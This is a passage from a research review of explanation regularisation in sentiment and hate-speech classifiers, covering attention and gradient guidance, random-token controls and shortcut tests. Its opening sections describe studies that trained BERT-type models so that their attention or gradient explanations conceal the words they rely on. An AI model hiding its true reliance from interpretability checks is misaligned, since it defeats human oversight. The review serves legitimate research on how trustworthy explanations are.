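In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers to give chosen words little attention. In one task, the label of a biography depended entirely on its gendered pronouns. An ordinary BERT classifier gave these pronouns 80.8 per cent of its attention on average. A second classifier, trained to give them little attention, gave them less than 0.001 per cent but was still 99.9 per cent accurate. Without the pronouns, BERT was only 72.8 per cent accurate, so the second classifier must still have depended on them.

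A recurrent network in the same study provides direct evidence of mixing. After training, the researchers set its remaining attention on the pronouns to zero, and it still classified more than 99 per cent of the biographies correctly, because information from the pronouns had already spread to neighbouring positions. In the same test, the accuracy of a simpler model that couldn't pass information between words fell to about 50 per cent. That model had compensated with longer vectors for the pronouns, as described above for rollout. BERT must have used a route other than mixing between words, because Pruthi and colleagues had blocked the exchange of information between the pronouns and the other words.

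Gradients can also be altered. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) changed BERT classifiers so that a version of input times gradient highlighted irrelevant words. In a sentiment classifier, the first word of the text had the highest score in 99.5 per cent of cases, up from 8.3 per cent, although 99 per cent of the predictions stayed the same. Integrated gradients were the hardest to alter. The first word scored highest in 2.8 per cent of cases, up from 2.2 per cent, but a further adjustment to the classifier raised this to 47.8 per cent.

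A function's gradient can change a lot while its output barely changes. For example, *x* + 0.01 sin(1000*x*) never differs from *x* by more than 0.01, but its gradient swings between −9 and 11. Input times gradient can therefore give very different attributions for two nearly identical functions. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the path from 0 to 1, where the swings largely cancel, so with enough steps it assigns *x* between 0.99 and 1.01.

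In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) altered three image networks to change their saliency maps, which score each region of an image for its contribution to the prediction. The new maps could highlight the empty border of a picture, for example, while accuracy fell by between 0.2 and 3.1 percentage points. To check whether the alteration had also changed what a network relied on, they took one of the networks and disturbed image regions in the order given by the original map. This affected the original and altered versions almost equally. Disturbing regions in the order given by the new map did less damage than a random order, so the new map misidentified the regions the altered network relied on.

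Heo and colleagues also found that altering one method's maps often altered another's. When they targeted layer-wise relevance propagation, the maps of a second method, Grad-CAM, met their threshold for a successful alteration in 0 to 96.5 per cent of images, depending on the network and the kind of alteration. Both methods use gradients or something close to them. This matters for any test with non-guided methods, because scores from a related method can move towards the human rationale even if the model relies on the same words as before.

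### What follows for explanation regularisation

Heo and colleagues minimised a classification loss plus λ times a loss on the explanation, as explanation regularisation does, but with a different target for the explanation. A model can therefore reach a low explanation loss and good accuracy while its reliance on the words stays the same, whether the guided method uses attention or gradients.

The results don't establish that ordinary training usually works this way. In these experiments, the targets directed attention away from the evidence the networks were using, and often away from anything useful. A biography classifier that has to identify gender without attending to pronouns can meet both demands only if its attention doesn't reflect the words it relies on. With a rationale such as "hate", a classifier can meet both demands by relying on the marked word, because that word does help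 to predict the label. Training might make the classifier depend more on "hate", shift its attention without reducing its dependence on "!", or do some of each.

Network size probably affects which of these happens. In one task from Pruthi and colleagues, the sentiment of a review determined the label, but the model had to attend to an unrelated sentence. Their simplest model's accuracy fell from 70.7 per cent to 48.4, about the level of guessing, while BERT's stayed above 90. They speculate that the smaller models lacked the capacity to meet both demands. Most studies of explanation regularisation use networks of BERT's size, which have ample capacity to keep a shortcut and still match the human marks.

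## What do other attribution methods show after the training?

If training has made a classifier rely on "hate", attribution methods that played no part in the training should also score "hate" higher than before. If only the guided method's scores have changed, the classifier has probably satisfied the explanation loss in some other way. Ferreira and colleagues built their study on this comparison. In the version presented in January 2025 at COLING, a computational linguistics conference, they conclude that the link between explanation regularisation and reliance on marked words "has been overstated", and that greater reliance doesn't seem to cause the better results on out-of-domain data. Their evidence is stronger on reliance than on accuracy.

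### The set-up

They trained BigBird-RoBERTa-base, a 12-layer relative of BERT that accepts long texts, on 6,920 SST snippets with rule-based rationales. They measured attributions on another 872 snippets, which they also used to choose settings, and tested classification on 1,821 more. The out-of-domain data were 399 film reviews from a dataset called Movies, and 5,000 reviews each from IMDB, Yelp and the film and television section of Amazon. They repeated each kind of training with 15 random seeds, numbers that determine chance elements such as the order of the training examples. This matters because two runs with otherwise identical settings can differ by several points on unfamiliar reviews.

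Of these out-of-domain datasets, only Movies came with human rationales, and its reviews are too long for ALTI and DecompX. Ferreira and colleagues therefore prepared Yelp-50. They took 55 short Yelp reviews, marked the evidence in five by hand, and gave those five as examples to the language model Llama 3 8B, which marked the other 50. They then corrected Llama's marks where necessary. These rationales may be closer to Llama's choices than ones a person marks from scratch.

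The explanation loss used mean absolute error. Ferreira and colleagues scored each classifier with all three guided methods, regardless of which one it had trained with, and also with ALTI and both versions of DecompX. ALTI and DecompX had done best in their deletion tests, so their scores deserve the most weight here. Input times gradient and DecompX with the head give signed scores, but the researchers ignored the sign, so a word that counts against the predicted label ranks as high as one that counts equally strongly for it.

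### Joint training moved the guided attention and little else

The table gives the plausibility AUC on the SST validation snippets, in per cent. An asterisk marks the guided method.

| Training | Top-layer attention | Rollout | Input times gradient | ALTI | DecompX with head | DecompX without head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 58.5 | 57.5 |
| Joint, attention | 78.6* | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 58.4 | 57.8 |
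| Joint, rollout | 37.0 | 28.7* | 50.8 | 60.2 | 58.6 | 57.4 |
| Joint, input times gradient | 44.6 | 27.6 | 53.8* | 61.7 | 58.0 | 57.6 |

Guiding attention raised its AUC from 35.6 to 78.6 per cent, but the AUC for DecompX with the classification head barely changed, going from 58.5 to 58.4 per cent. The rise in attention's AUC is therefore not enough to show that the classifier had learned to use the marked words.

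ALTI is a partial exception, but its results are at best weak evidence that the model relies more on the tokens it was trained to attend to. Its AUC rose from 59.0 to 64.5 per cent, with standard deviations of 2.8 and 2.4 across the seeds, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. Ferreira and colleagues call the effect small. ALTI's calculation includes the attention in the top layer, so a change confined to that layer could raise its scores. DecompX also includes that attention but, unlike ALTI, follows it through the feed-forward networks, and its scores didn't rise. On Yelp-50, ALTI's AUC rose only from 66.2 to 67.4 per cent, which is within the variation between seeds.

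The other two measures of plausibility give the same result. Average precision summarises how many of the top-ranked tokens are marked, over a range of cut-offs. It rose from 39.8 to 76.7 per cent for the guided attention and went from 59.8 to 59.5 per cent for DecompX with the head. Recall at *k*, the share of marked tokens that rank among the top *k*, rose from 32.0 to 67.9 per cent for attention and stayed at about 51 per cent for DecompX.

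Plausibility scores also depend heavily on the texts and the marks. The top-layer attention of the labels-only classifier had an AUC of 35.6 per cent on SST, 51.9 on Yelp-50 and 70.0 on Movies. Guidance raised the AUC by 17.8 points on Yelp-50, to 69.7, but by only 4.6 points on Movies, to 74.6. Average precision on Movies was still only 34.9 per cent after guidance.

An AUC might not reflect a change in the ranking that doesn't move the marked tokens up, so Ferreira and colleagues also compared the rankings directly. Kendall's rank correlation counts the pairs of tokens that two rankings put in the same order, subtracts the pairs they put in opposite orders, and divides by the number of pairs. If one classifier ranks the words "hate", "movie", "I", "this", and another ranks them "movie", "hate", "I", "this", the rankings agree on five of the six pairs, so the correlation is (5 − 1)/6, or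 0.67.

Two labels-only classifiers trained with different seeds also disagree to some extent, so the researchers used the correlations between such classifiers as a baseline. After joint training on attention, the guided classifier and a labels-only one mostly ranked words about as similarly as two labels-only ones did. This was true on both SST and Yelp-50 for every attribution method except attention itself. The comparison doesn't use rationales, so any errors in the partly machine-made Yelp marks can't have affected it.

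The AUC in individual layers shows where the change took place. These are the figures for five of the 12 layers, counted from the input, with DecompX computed without the classification head:

| Layer | Attention, labels only | Attention, guided | DecompX, labels only | DecompX, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 37 | 35 | 35 |
| 5 | 30 | 30 | 37 | 37 |
| 9 | 31 | 32 | 45 | 44 |
| 11 | 37 | 45 | 53 | 54 |
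| 12 | 36 | 79 | 57 | 58 |

Attention in the layer just below the top rose by eight points, so Ferreira and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they say that only the top layer changed. Still, the DecompX results changed by at most one point in any of these layers. We would expect this if the classifier keeps using unmarked words in layers that the loss doesn't cover, as in the two-layer example with "hate" and the exclamation mark.

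### A small and uncertain gain in accuracy

Joint training raised the average scores on unfamiliar reviews. The table gives macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels, with the standard deviation across 15 seeds.

| Training | SST test | Movies | Yelp | IMDB | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 94.4 ± 0.5 | 91.0 ± 4.4 | 94.4 ± 1.0 | 91.2 ± 1.6 | 83.9 ± 0.9 |
| Joint, attention | 94.3 ± 0.7 | 93.1 ± 2.4 | 95.1 ± 0.4 | 91.9 ± 1.1 | 84.1 ± 0.6 |
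| Joint, rollout | 94.1 ± 0.8 | 92.7 ± 2.7 | 94.8 ± 0.7 | 91.9 ± 1.0 | 84.2 ± 0.5 |
| Joint, input times gradient | 94.1 ± 0.6 | 91.1 ± 3.4 | 94.7 ± 0.5 | 91.3 ± 1.4 | 84.3 ± 0.9 |

The largest gain, 2.1 points on Movies with guided attention, is smaller than the standard deviation between seeds. A two-sided Welch's t-test on the published means and standard deviations gives it a p-value of about 0.12. The gains from guided attention on IMDB and Amazon are even less certain. Only the 0.7-point gain on Yelp has a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05, and it would not be significant after correcting for tests on four datasets.

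Joshi and colleagues had reported that guiding last-layer attention raised accuracy on film reviews by 6.4 points, using the same network, training data and scoring function but only three runs. With 15 runs, most of that gain disappears. Ferreira and colleagues observe that a few poor runs lower the labels-only average, and suggest that explanation regularisation mainly makes such runs rarer. The standard deviation on Movies fell from 4.4 to 2.4 points, which fits this reading.

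Guiding rollout raised average F1 on Movies by 1.7 points, nearly as much as guiding attention did, but no attribution method's results changed appreciably, not even rollout's own. If the gain is real, greater reliance on marked words, the usual explanation, is unlikely to be its cause. The added loss may help for reasons largely unrelated to which words it favours. Herrewijnen and colleagues tested this possibility by training attention on randomly selected tokens.

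### Why guided rollout barely responded

To find out how low each explanation loss could go, Ferreira and colleagues trained networks on that loss alone, ignoring the labels. They then compared these networks with the jointly trained classifiers, using the SST validation snippets:

| Guided method | Loss, trained on it alone | Loss, joint training | AUC, trained on it alone | AUC, joint training |
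|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-layer attention | 0.030 | 0.040 | 89.0 | 78.6 |
| Rollout | 0.032 | 0.064 | 89.4 | 28.7 |
| Input times gradient | 0.349 | 0.432 | 84.3 | 53.8 |

Rollout scores can therefore match the human marks very well, but joint training left the rollout loss at 0.064, twice its lowest reachable value. The small possible reduction in total loss helps to explain why. With λ at 1, bringing the rollout loss down to 0.032 would lower the total loss by 0.032. If the classifier's probability for the correct label fell from 0.90 to 0.87, its cross-entropy would rise from 0.105 to 0.139, which would more than cancel that reduction.

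The researchers' choice of λ had a similar effect, since they tried only values near 1 and selected among them by classification loss. The joint experiments with rollout and input times gradient are therefore a fair test of the method as people have used it, but they provide little evidence about what happens when a global method actually guides the classifier.

Ferreira and colleagues trained classifiers with λ at values from 0 to 100, with five runs for each. At 100, the same reduction in the rollout loss would lower the total loss by 3.2 instead of 0.032, and the explanation loss fell to its lowest reachable value. With attention, the explanation loss fell even at small values of λ, whereas with rollout it fell only at large ones. In both cases, cross-entropy rose as the explanation loss fell, and it rose more with rollout. Input times gradient behaved similarly.

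They conclude that the two losses have no synergy. If the marked words were the best evidence for the label, pushing a classifier towards them should improve its classification, or at least not worsen it. Instead, cross-entropy rose somewhat on the SST validation snippets, even though the rationales came from SST. But cross-entropy also rises when a classifier merely becomes less confident in correct answers, so the sweep alone doesn't show that the classifiers made more mistakes.

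One detail complicates the comparison between attention and rollout. Following Joshi and colleagues, Ferreira and colleagues multiply the attention weights by 100 inside the explanation loss and then apply softmax. They describe this step for guided attention only. It exaggerates small differences enormously:

| Token | I | hate | this | movie | Mean absolute error against (0, 1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
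| Attention weight | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| After rescaling | 0.017 | 0.948 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.026 |

A difference of 0.04 between the attention weights on "hate" and the other words almost completely satisfies this version of the loss. "Hate" would then supply 28 per cent of what the CLS position takes in through attention, hardly more than any other word. So the rescaling, as well as the restriction to a single layer, may have made guided attention easier to satisfy. It could also explain the unchanged DecompX scores, since the top layer may still have taken information directly from the other positions rather than through the "hate" vector. The AUC can't distinguish these cases because it depends only on the order of the weights.

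### Holding the explanation loss below a bound

Constrained training removes the trade-off that let the classifiers neglect the explanation loss. With θ for the network's weights and *b* for the bound on that loss, the objective is:

$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{cls}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{\text{expl}}(\theta) \le b$$

Ordinary training software can't impose such a condition directly. Ferreira and colleagues use Lagrangian relaxation, a standard technique that turns the condition into a penalty with an adjustable weight μ:

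$$\min_\theta\; \max_{\mu \ge 0}\; L_{\text{cls}}(\theta) + \mu\,\bigl(L_{\text{expl}}(\theta) - b\bigr)$$

Here μ weights the explanation loss, as λ does, but a separate optimiser with its own learning rate adjusts μ during training. μ grows while the explanation loss is above the bound, which strengthens the penalty, and shrinks once the loss is below it, which gives the classification loss more relative weight again.

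To set the bounds, the researchers took the networks trained only on the explanation loss, averaged their lowest losses over three seeds and rounded the result. On the training data, the bounds were 0.035 for attention, 0.030 for rollout and 0.35 for input times gradient. On the validation data, they were 0.031, 0.031 and 0.35. In each run, the researchers considered only the saved versions of the classifier whose explanation loss on the validation data was less than 1.1 times the validation bound (about 0.034 for rollout), and kept the one with the lowest cross-entropy. None of the joint runs had reached the corresponding limit.

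These bounds are strict, because to reach them a working classifier must match the marks almost as closely as a network with no other task. The table gives the resulting AUC on SST, again with an asterisk for the guided method. The last two rows show the networks that learned no labels.

| Training | Top-layer attention | Rollout | Input times gradient | ALTI | DecompX with head | DecompX without head |
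|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 58.5 | 57.5 |
| Constrained, attention | 87.6* | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 57.6 | 56.8 |
| Constrained, rollout | 63.2 | 89.1* | 67.6 | 87.9 | 76.9 | 81.3 |
| Constrained, input times gradient | 63.9 | 42.9 | 81.5* | 74.8 | 61.3 | 64.8 |
| Explanation loss only, attention | 89.0* | 29.6 | 53.2 | 78.2 | 52.0 | 53.0 |
| Explanation loss only, rollout | 81.1 | 89.4* | 72.9 | 88.2 | 77.1 | 83.3 |

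With constrained rollout, every method's attributions moved closer to the human marks. DecompX's score rose from 57.5 to 81.3 per cent without the classification head, and from 58.5 to 76.9 with it. In the fifth layer, the AUC rose from 30 to 80 per cent for the attention weights and from 37 to 79 for DecompX. On Yelp-50, the rankings also differed clearly from those of ordinary classifiers.

These increases make the flat results for guided attention more convincing, because they show that DecompX can detect such a change. They are somewhat weaker evidence that the model relies more on the tokens it was trained to attend to. A loss on rollout trains the attention weights in all 12 layers, and ALTI and DecompX both use those weights, so part of the increase may come from the weights themselves. But DecompX with the head also tracks what the rest of the network does with the information, and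 its 18-point rise would be hard to produce if the label still depended on the same words as before.

Constrained attention did not have this effect. The guided scores came close to the best that any network achieved, ALTI rose more than under joint training, to 68.3 per cent, and attention in the layer below the top rose from 37 to 60. However, both versions of DecompX ended slightly below where they had started.

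The networks trained only on the attention loss had no labels to predict, and so no shortcut to preserve, yet DecompX without the head scored them at 53.0 per cent, below the labels-only classifier. Ferreira and colleagues' explanation, that the model hides implausible computations in the lower layers, doesn't account for this score, because these networks had no shortcut to hide. A simpler explanation is that a loss on top-layer attention doesn't require the marked words to contribute more to the final CLS vector, so training doesn't increase their contribution.

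Outside SST, even constrained rollout had a weaker effect. On Yelp-50, DecompX rose from 60.3 to 67.9 per cent without the head and from 59.5 to 65.5 with it, about a third of the increase on SST. On Movies, the guided rollout scores rose from 49.6 to 62.8 per cent, but top-layer attention rose only from 70.0 to 71.1 and input times gradient from 58.1 to 59.3. Since ALTI and DecompX couldn't process these full-length film reviews, there is little evidence that the classifiers relied more on the marked words in them. A rule learned from snippets of 25 tokens may not carry over well to reviews 30 times as long, or to marks people made under different instructions.

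### What the constrained classifiers lost

Classification suffered wherever the attributions of other methods improved. These are the macro F1 scores with standard deviations across 15 seeds:

| Training | SST test | Movies | Yelp | IMDB | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 94.4 ± 0.5 | 91.0 ± 4.4 | 94.4 ± 1.0 | 91.2 ± 1.6 | 83.9 ± 0.9 |
| Constrained, attention | 94.5 ± 0.5 | 90.6 ± 4.8 | 94.5 ± 1.3 | 90.7 ± 2.2 | 83.4 ± 1.1 |
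| Constrained, rollout | 91.1 ± 0.8 | 89.6 ± 2.7 | 92.4 ± 0.8 | 89.2 ± 0.9 | 81.4 ± 0.8 |
| Constrained, input times gradient | 91.6 ± 1.5 | 75.8 ± 15.1 | 89.0 ± 6.2 | 83.4 ± 7.6 | 80.0 ± 2.6 |

Constrained rollout lowered F1 on the SST test set from 94.4 to 91.1. F1 also fell by 2.0 points on Yelp and IMDB and by 2.5 on Amazon, all well beyond what variation between seeds would explain. The 1.5-point drop on Movies could be chance.

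Ferreira and colleagues describe this as a disconnect between relying on plausible words and doing well on unfamiliar data. The scores fit this description, but the largest drop was on SST, the familiar data. The classifiers became worse at classifying sentiment in general, and there is no evidence that they became especially bad on new sources. Their results on film reviews also varied less from run to run. These results don't rule out that the classifiers stopped using some shortcuts, but also lost some useful evidence.

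The drop in accuracy is unsurprising, because a bound this strict leaves classifiers little room to use relevant words that the rule didn't mark. Ferreira and colleagues refer to "(over-)reliance" on plausible tokens and ask how much extra plausibility would be desirable. Classifiers with a looser bound on rollout might have kept most of their accuracy while still shifting some of their reliance, but the constrained experiments cover only the extreme. The λ sweep with rollout did include intermediate values, and it indicated that cross-entropy worsened along the way, though only on SST.

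Constrained input times gradient gave the worst and least stable results, with an average F1 of 75.8 on Movies and a standard deviation of 15.1 points. Both losses fell for only about one seed in three, so the researchers trained extra classifiers until they had 15 to report. These scores are a good reason not to use the method in this form, but they are weak evidence about the effect of relying on marked words, because training that fails this often may damage a classifier for unrelated reasons.

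The detailed scores don't support the paper's summary table, which lists better out-of-domain classification as a benefit of constrained attention. Compared with training on labels only, constrained attention scored slightly lower on Movies, IMDB and Amazon and 0.1 points higher on Yelp, all within the variation between seeds. Constrained training raised the AUC of the guided attention well above the level that joint training reached, but it didn't produce the small average gains seen with joint training. If closer attention to the marked words had caused those gains, they should have grown.

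### Plausibility did not predict accuracy

Individual runs differ a lot on unfamiliar data, so Ferreira and colleagues looked for a measurement that could predict which classifiers would do well. They plotted each classifier's F1 on Movies against its F1 on SST and against its plausibility on SST, measured using DecompX with the classification head. Neither plot had a clear trend. They found no better predictor using other unfamiliar datasets, attribution methods or measures of plausibility.

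They also measured plausibility on unfamiliar texts from Movies and Yelp-50, and again found no correlation with F1 on the same texts. A developer with only SST data therefore can't pick the classifier that will generalise best by checking how closely each classifier's attributions match the human marks.

This finding is useful in practice but weaker as evidence about causes. Accuracy on SST didn't predict accuracy on Movies either, but that doesn't show that skill at judging sentiment in snippets has no bearing on judging it in reviews. The comparison also mixes ordinary classifiers with constrained ones, and constrained rollout raised plausibility while making the classifiers generally worse, which could mask a benefit from more moderate changes. Among ordinary classifiers, plausibility varied too little between seeds to predict much (the standard deviation was 1.6 points for DecompX with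 the head on SST).

The measurements on unfamiliar texts are also coarse. The researchers used input times gradient for these plots because it could process the long Movies reviews, although it had done worse than ALTI and DecompX in their deletion tests. Yelp-50 has only 50 reviews, so one misclassified review changes accuracy by two points. An ordinary classifier with 94 per cent accuracy gets three wrong, which leaves little room to distinguish a good classifier from a very good one.

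### One network and one task

All these results come from one pre-trained network and one task, sentiment analysis. Ferreira and colleagues acknowledge both limits, but think results on other tasks are unlikely to differ because their questions concern the method itself.

That seems reasonable for the results on top-layer attention, because the loss doesn't constrain the lower layers, whatever the labels mean. The gap between the guided scores and DecompX's scores could still vary with the size of the network.

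The loss of accuracy is less likely to carry over unchanged to other settings, because it depends on how much relevant evidence the marked words leave out. Strict guidance could reduce accuracy much less with a different marking procedure, or on a task where a few words decide the label. It could reduce it more on a task such as natural language inference, where the label depends on how the words of two sentences relate and the marked words may not be enough to recover that relation.

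## Would training on random words help as much?

Joint training raised scores on unfamiliar reviews slightly even where the attribution scores hardly moved, so the improvement may not come from the marked words. A control experiment could test this by training one classifier to attend to "hate" in "I hate this movie" and another to attend to "this", with everything else the same. If both improve equally over a classifier trained only on labels, information about which word justifies the label can't have caused the improvement, because the second classifier never received it. The improvement would then not be evidence that either classifier relies on "hate", though it wouldn't rule that out.

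### An early case from image research

In visual question answering, a model answers questions about a picture. Models often use only the wording of the question, for instance answering "no" to most yes/no questions because "no" was more common in training. The VQA-CPv2 dataset exposes this because each answer's frequency differs between the training and test data. Two methods, HINT and SCR, had raised test accuracy on it by 8 to 10 points. Both train the network to have larger gradients at the image regions that people considered relevant.

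Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the training with the wrong regions. In one version they reversed the human importance scores, so that the least relevant regions counted as the most relevant. In two others they used random scores, which were fixed in one and redrawn on every pass through the data in the other. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

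| Regions used in training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary network) | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| Relevant | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random, redrawn | 48.1 | 49.2 |

None of the differences between training on relevant, irrelevant and random regions was statistically significant. The versions also tended to get the same questions right. HINT trained on relevant regions agreed with its irrelevant and random versions on about 90 to 92 per cent of questions, and with the ordinary network on 84 per cent.

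The gain came almost entirely from yes/no questions, where HINT raised accuracy from 41.1 to 65.2 per cent. "No" was the more common answer in training and "yes" in the test, so making the model less likely to answer "no" was enough to help. On questions about numbers, which often require finding and counting objects, accuracy rose only from 12.0 to 13.8 per cent. HINT also lowered accuracy on the training data from 84.0 to 73.9 per cent. On a related dataset whose answer frequencies are the same in training and test, it lowered accuracy on new questions from 64.4 to 61.3 per cent.

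Shrestha and colleagues reasoned that any loss that made the network less certain of its training answers should work as well, and proposed one that uses no image regions at all:

$$L = \text{BCE}(P, A) + \lambda\,\text{BCE}(P, 0)$$

BCE is binary cross-entropy, *P* is the list of scores that the network gives to the possible answers, and *A* is the list of correct scores. The second term penalises every score above zero, including the score of the correct answer. If λ is 1 and the correct score is 1, the loss is lowest when the network gives that answer 0.5, and any higher score increases the loss. When this loss was applied to a fixed 1 per cent of the training questions, the network reached 48.9 per cent accuracy, about the same as with HINT and SCR.

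These results explain the reported gains, but they don't show that using the right regions would be useless. Even when HINT was trained on relevant regions, its gradients had a rank correlation of only 0.10 with the human scores, compared with 0.01 for the ordinary network. In about 70 per cent of HINT's correct answers, the region with the greatest influence wasn't among the three most relevant ones. The network had hardly learned to use the right regions, so the experiment couldn't measure the benefit of doing so.

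### Human and random words

Controls with text have given mixed results. Stacey and colleagues' shuffled rationales, described earlier, lowered accuracy on natural language inference. In a master's thesis, *BERT, but Better*, Pieke (2023) trained BERT on 1,200 film reviews with either human rationales or flipped ones, which made every unmarked word a target. On Yelp reviews, both versions beat ordinary BERT on every measure, and the human rationales did best. On beer reviews, the human rationales gave higher accuracy than the flipped ones but a lower F1.

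Herrewijnen and colleagues presented the most extensive comparison in March 2026 at EACL, a computational linguistics conference. They trained BERT and DeBERTa on four datasets: full-length film reviews and SST snippets for sentiment, HateXplain for hate speech, and VAST for stance detection (judging whether a comment is for or against something). They used between 100 examples and the full training set, with three random seeds per setting, and also tested the classifiers on data from other sources. Their explanation loss guided top-layer attention using the five scoring functions described earlier, from mean absolute error to attention mass.

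The control target for each text was the same number of tokens as people had marked, chosen at random from the unmarked tokens where possible. If "hate" was marked in "I hate this movie", the target would be "I", "this" or "movie". This is a stricter test than choosing from all the words, because the target leaves out the words that people consider relevant.

The table gives F1 scores for BERT trained on film reviews, averaged over the five scoring functions. The other sources are Yelp reviews, consumer product reviews and two sets of sentences designed to be difficult.

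| Training reviews | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,472 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same source, labels only | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Same source, human rationales | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Same source, random tokens | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Other sources, labels only | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Other sources, human rationales | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Other sources, random tokens | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

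With 500 reviews, training the model to attend to random tokens helped on unfamiliar data as much as training it to attend to human rationales. With all 1,472 reviews, neither helped on unfamiliar data. On reviews from the same source as the training data, human rationales scored about two points higher than random tokens at the three larger training-set sizes. This difference could be a small effect of the rationales' content, or it could be chance.

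The other tasks gave similar results. With all the HateXplain posts, average F1 on three unfamiliar hate speech datasets was 0.60 for labels only, 0.62 for human rationales and 0.61 for random tokens. With all the stance data, the average score on one unfamiliar dataset was 0.49 for labels only and 0.50 for both human rationales and random tokens. On the other, it was 0.28 for labels only, 0.31 for human rationales and 0.32 for random tokens.

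DeBERTa improved less than BERT and sometimes got worse. When it was trained on all the film reviews, its F1 on one of the difficult sets fell from 0.70 to between 0.35 and 0.62 with human rationales, and to between 0.36 and 0.60 with random tokens. So the harm, like the benefit, had little to do with which tokens were used as targets. But many of the published DeBERTa scores are identical for human and random targets, which is unlikely for separately trained networks, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the one for BERT. The BERT results also contain a copying error, as the table for familiar hate speech data exactly repeats the SST table.

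The gains over labels-only training may be partly due to how Herrewijnen and colleagues chose the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the network's weights. For 100 SST snippets, their search gave a rate of 0.0000001 for the labels-only classifier and 0.00004 for the one guided with attention mass. About 35 updates at the lower rate can hardly have taught the classifier anything, and its F1 was 0.55. The guided classifiers reached 0.72 with human rationales and 0.73 with random tokens. The comparison between human and random targets is fairer, because the paper lists only one learning rate and one λ for both.

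### Spreading attention instead of directing it

The third target favoured no words at all. It comes from Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*. Their method rewards a classifier for spreading its attention widely, which they measure with entropy:

$$H = -\sum_t a_t \ln a_t$$

If attention is spread equally over four tokens, *H* is ln 4, or 1.39. If one token has all the attention, *H* is zero. The method calculates the entropy at every position, pools it within each layer, and subtracts it from the classification loss with a weight α:

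$$L = L_{\text{cls}} - \alpha\sum_l H^{(l)}$$

Here *l* runs over the layers. The aim is to make the vector at each position take in more of its context. Attanasio and colleagues think unintended bias most likely comes from words that take in little context. *Weigh Your Own Words* (2023) reports that their method reduced hate speech classifiers' overreliance on terms for social groups. The method needs neither human rationales nor a list of those terms.

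A rationale with few marked words concentrates attention on a few positions instead of spreading it out, yet HateXplain's training with rationales also reduced bias. *Should We Attend More or Less?* (2023) found that either raising or lowering attention entropy can improve fairness, depending on the model and the task. Improved fairness is therefore weak evidence that attention has moved to the right words.

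In Herrewijnen and colleagues' experiments, the entropy method performed about as well as training on labels alone, which seems to count against the idea that any added loss helps. But the loss in their paper is the entropy itself, without the minus sign needed to reward higher entropy. They then divide the loss by its starting value, which would cancel a minus sign anyway, so minimising the result would lower the entropy in either case. If their code follows the paper, these classifiers were rewarded for concentrating their attention, and the result is little evidence about the effect of spreading it.

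### Does the added loss work like noise?

Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that the explanation loss acts as noise that delays overfitting. An overfitted classifier has memorised details of its training examples that don't help with new ones. To test the idea, they shuffled the labels at random, so that "I hate this movie" might be labelled positive. The texts then no longer predict the labels, so a classifier can lower its training loss substantially only by memorising the examples.

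Without guidance, BERT began to overfit after about 100 training steps and DeBERTa after about 70. The guided classifiers didn't converge, and their loss curves looked much the same with human rationales as with random tokens. So the added loss hinders memorisation regardless of which tokens the model is trained to attend to.

It is less clear that the explanation loss acts as "noise", because a human rationale is a fixed target for each text rather than a random disturbance. The loss might instead take up so much of each update that the classifier learns the labels more slowly, in which case a lower learning rate or fewer training steps might have a similar effect. The shuffled-label test can't distinguish between these two explanations. Either would account for why random tokens help, and why the benefit disappears as the training set grows and overfitting becomes less of a problem.

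### SHAP scores did not follow the attention

Herrewijnen and colleagues also used SHAP to check which words the classifiers relied on, with 100 test texts per dataset (21 for stance). On SST, guiding BERT with KL divergence and human rationales raised the plausibility AUC of its attention from 49 to 83 per cent, while the AUC of its SHAP scores fell from 64 to 61 per cent. The SHAP AUC was also 61 per cent when BERT was guided with random tokens.

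They conclude that SHAP explanations don't reflect the changes in attention, but their correlations vary more than this suggests. For BERT guided by human rationales, the correlation between the two AUCs was 0.1 on SST but 0.7 on film reviews. The film review correlation may only reflect that both AUCs rose with the size of the training set.

The loss never trained the SHAP scores, so this result supports what Ferreira and colleagues found with DecompX. It also suggests why human and random targets do equally well. If guiding top-layer attention hardly changes which words a classifier relies on, the choice of target can't matter much. The random-word control tests the method as people have used it, but doesn't show whether a classifier that relied on the marked words would do better.

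### An exception: planted punctuation

Human rationales did clearly better when the training data contained a strong shortcut. Herrewijnen and colleagues planted the punctuation shortcut mentioned earlier in 25, 50 or 75 per cent of 500 film reviews, replacing full stops with exclamation marks in positive reviews and with question marks in negative ones. They tested the classifiers on three versions of the test reviews: with the same shortcut, with the shortcut reversed, and unmodified. A classifier that relies on punctuation would get nearly all the reversed reviews wrong.

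BERT trained on labels alone relied on the punctuation. With 25 per cent of the training reviews changed, its F1 was 1.00 on reviews with matching punctuation and 0.07 on reviews with reversed punctuation. With 75 per cent changed, its F1 on unmodified reviews was 0.55. The table gives BERT's scores with guidance, averaged over three seeds.

| Scoring function | Reversed, 25% planted: human | Reversed, 25% planted: random | Unmodified, 75% planted: human | Unmodified, 75% planted: random |
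|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention mass | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| KL divergence | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
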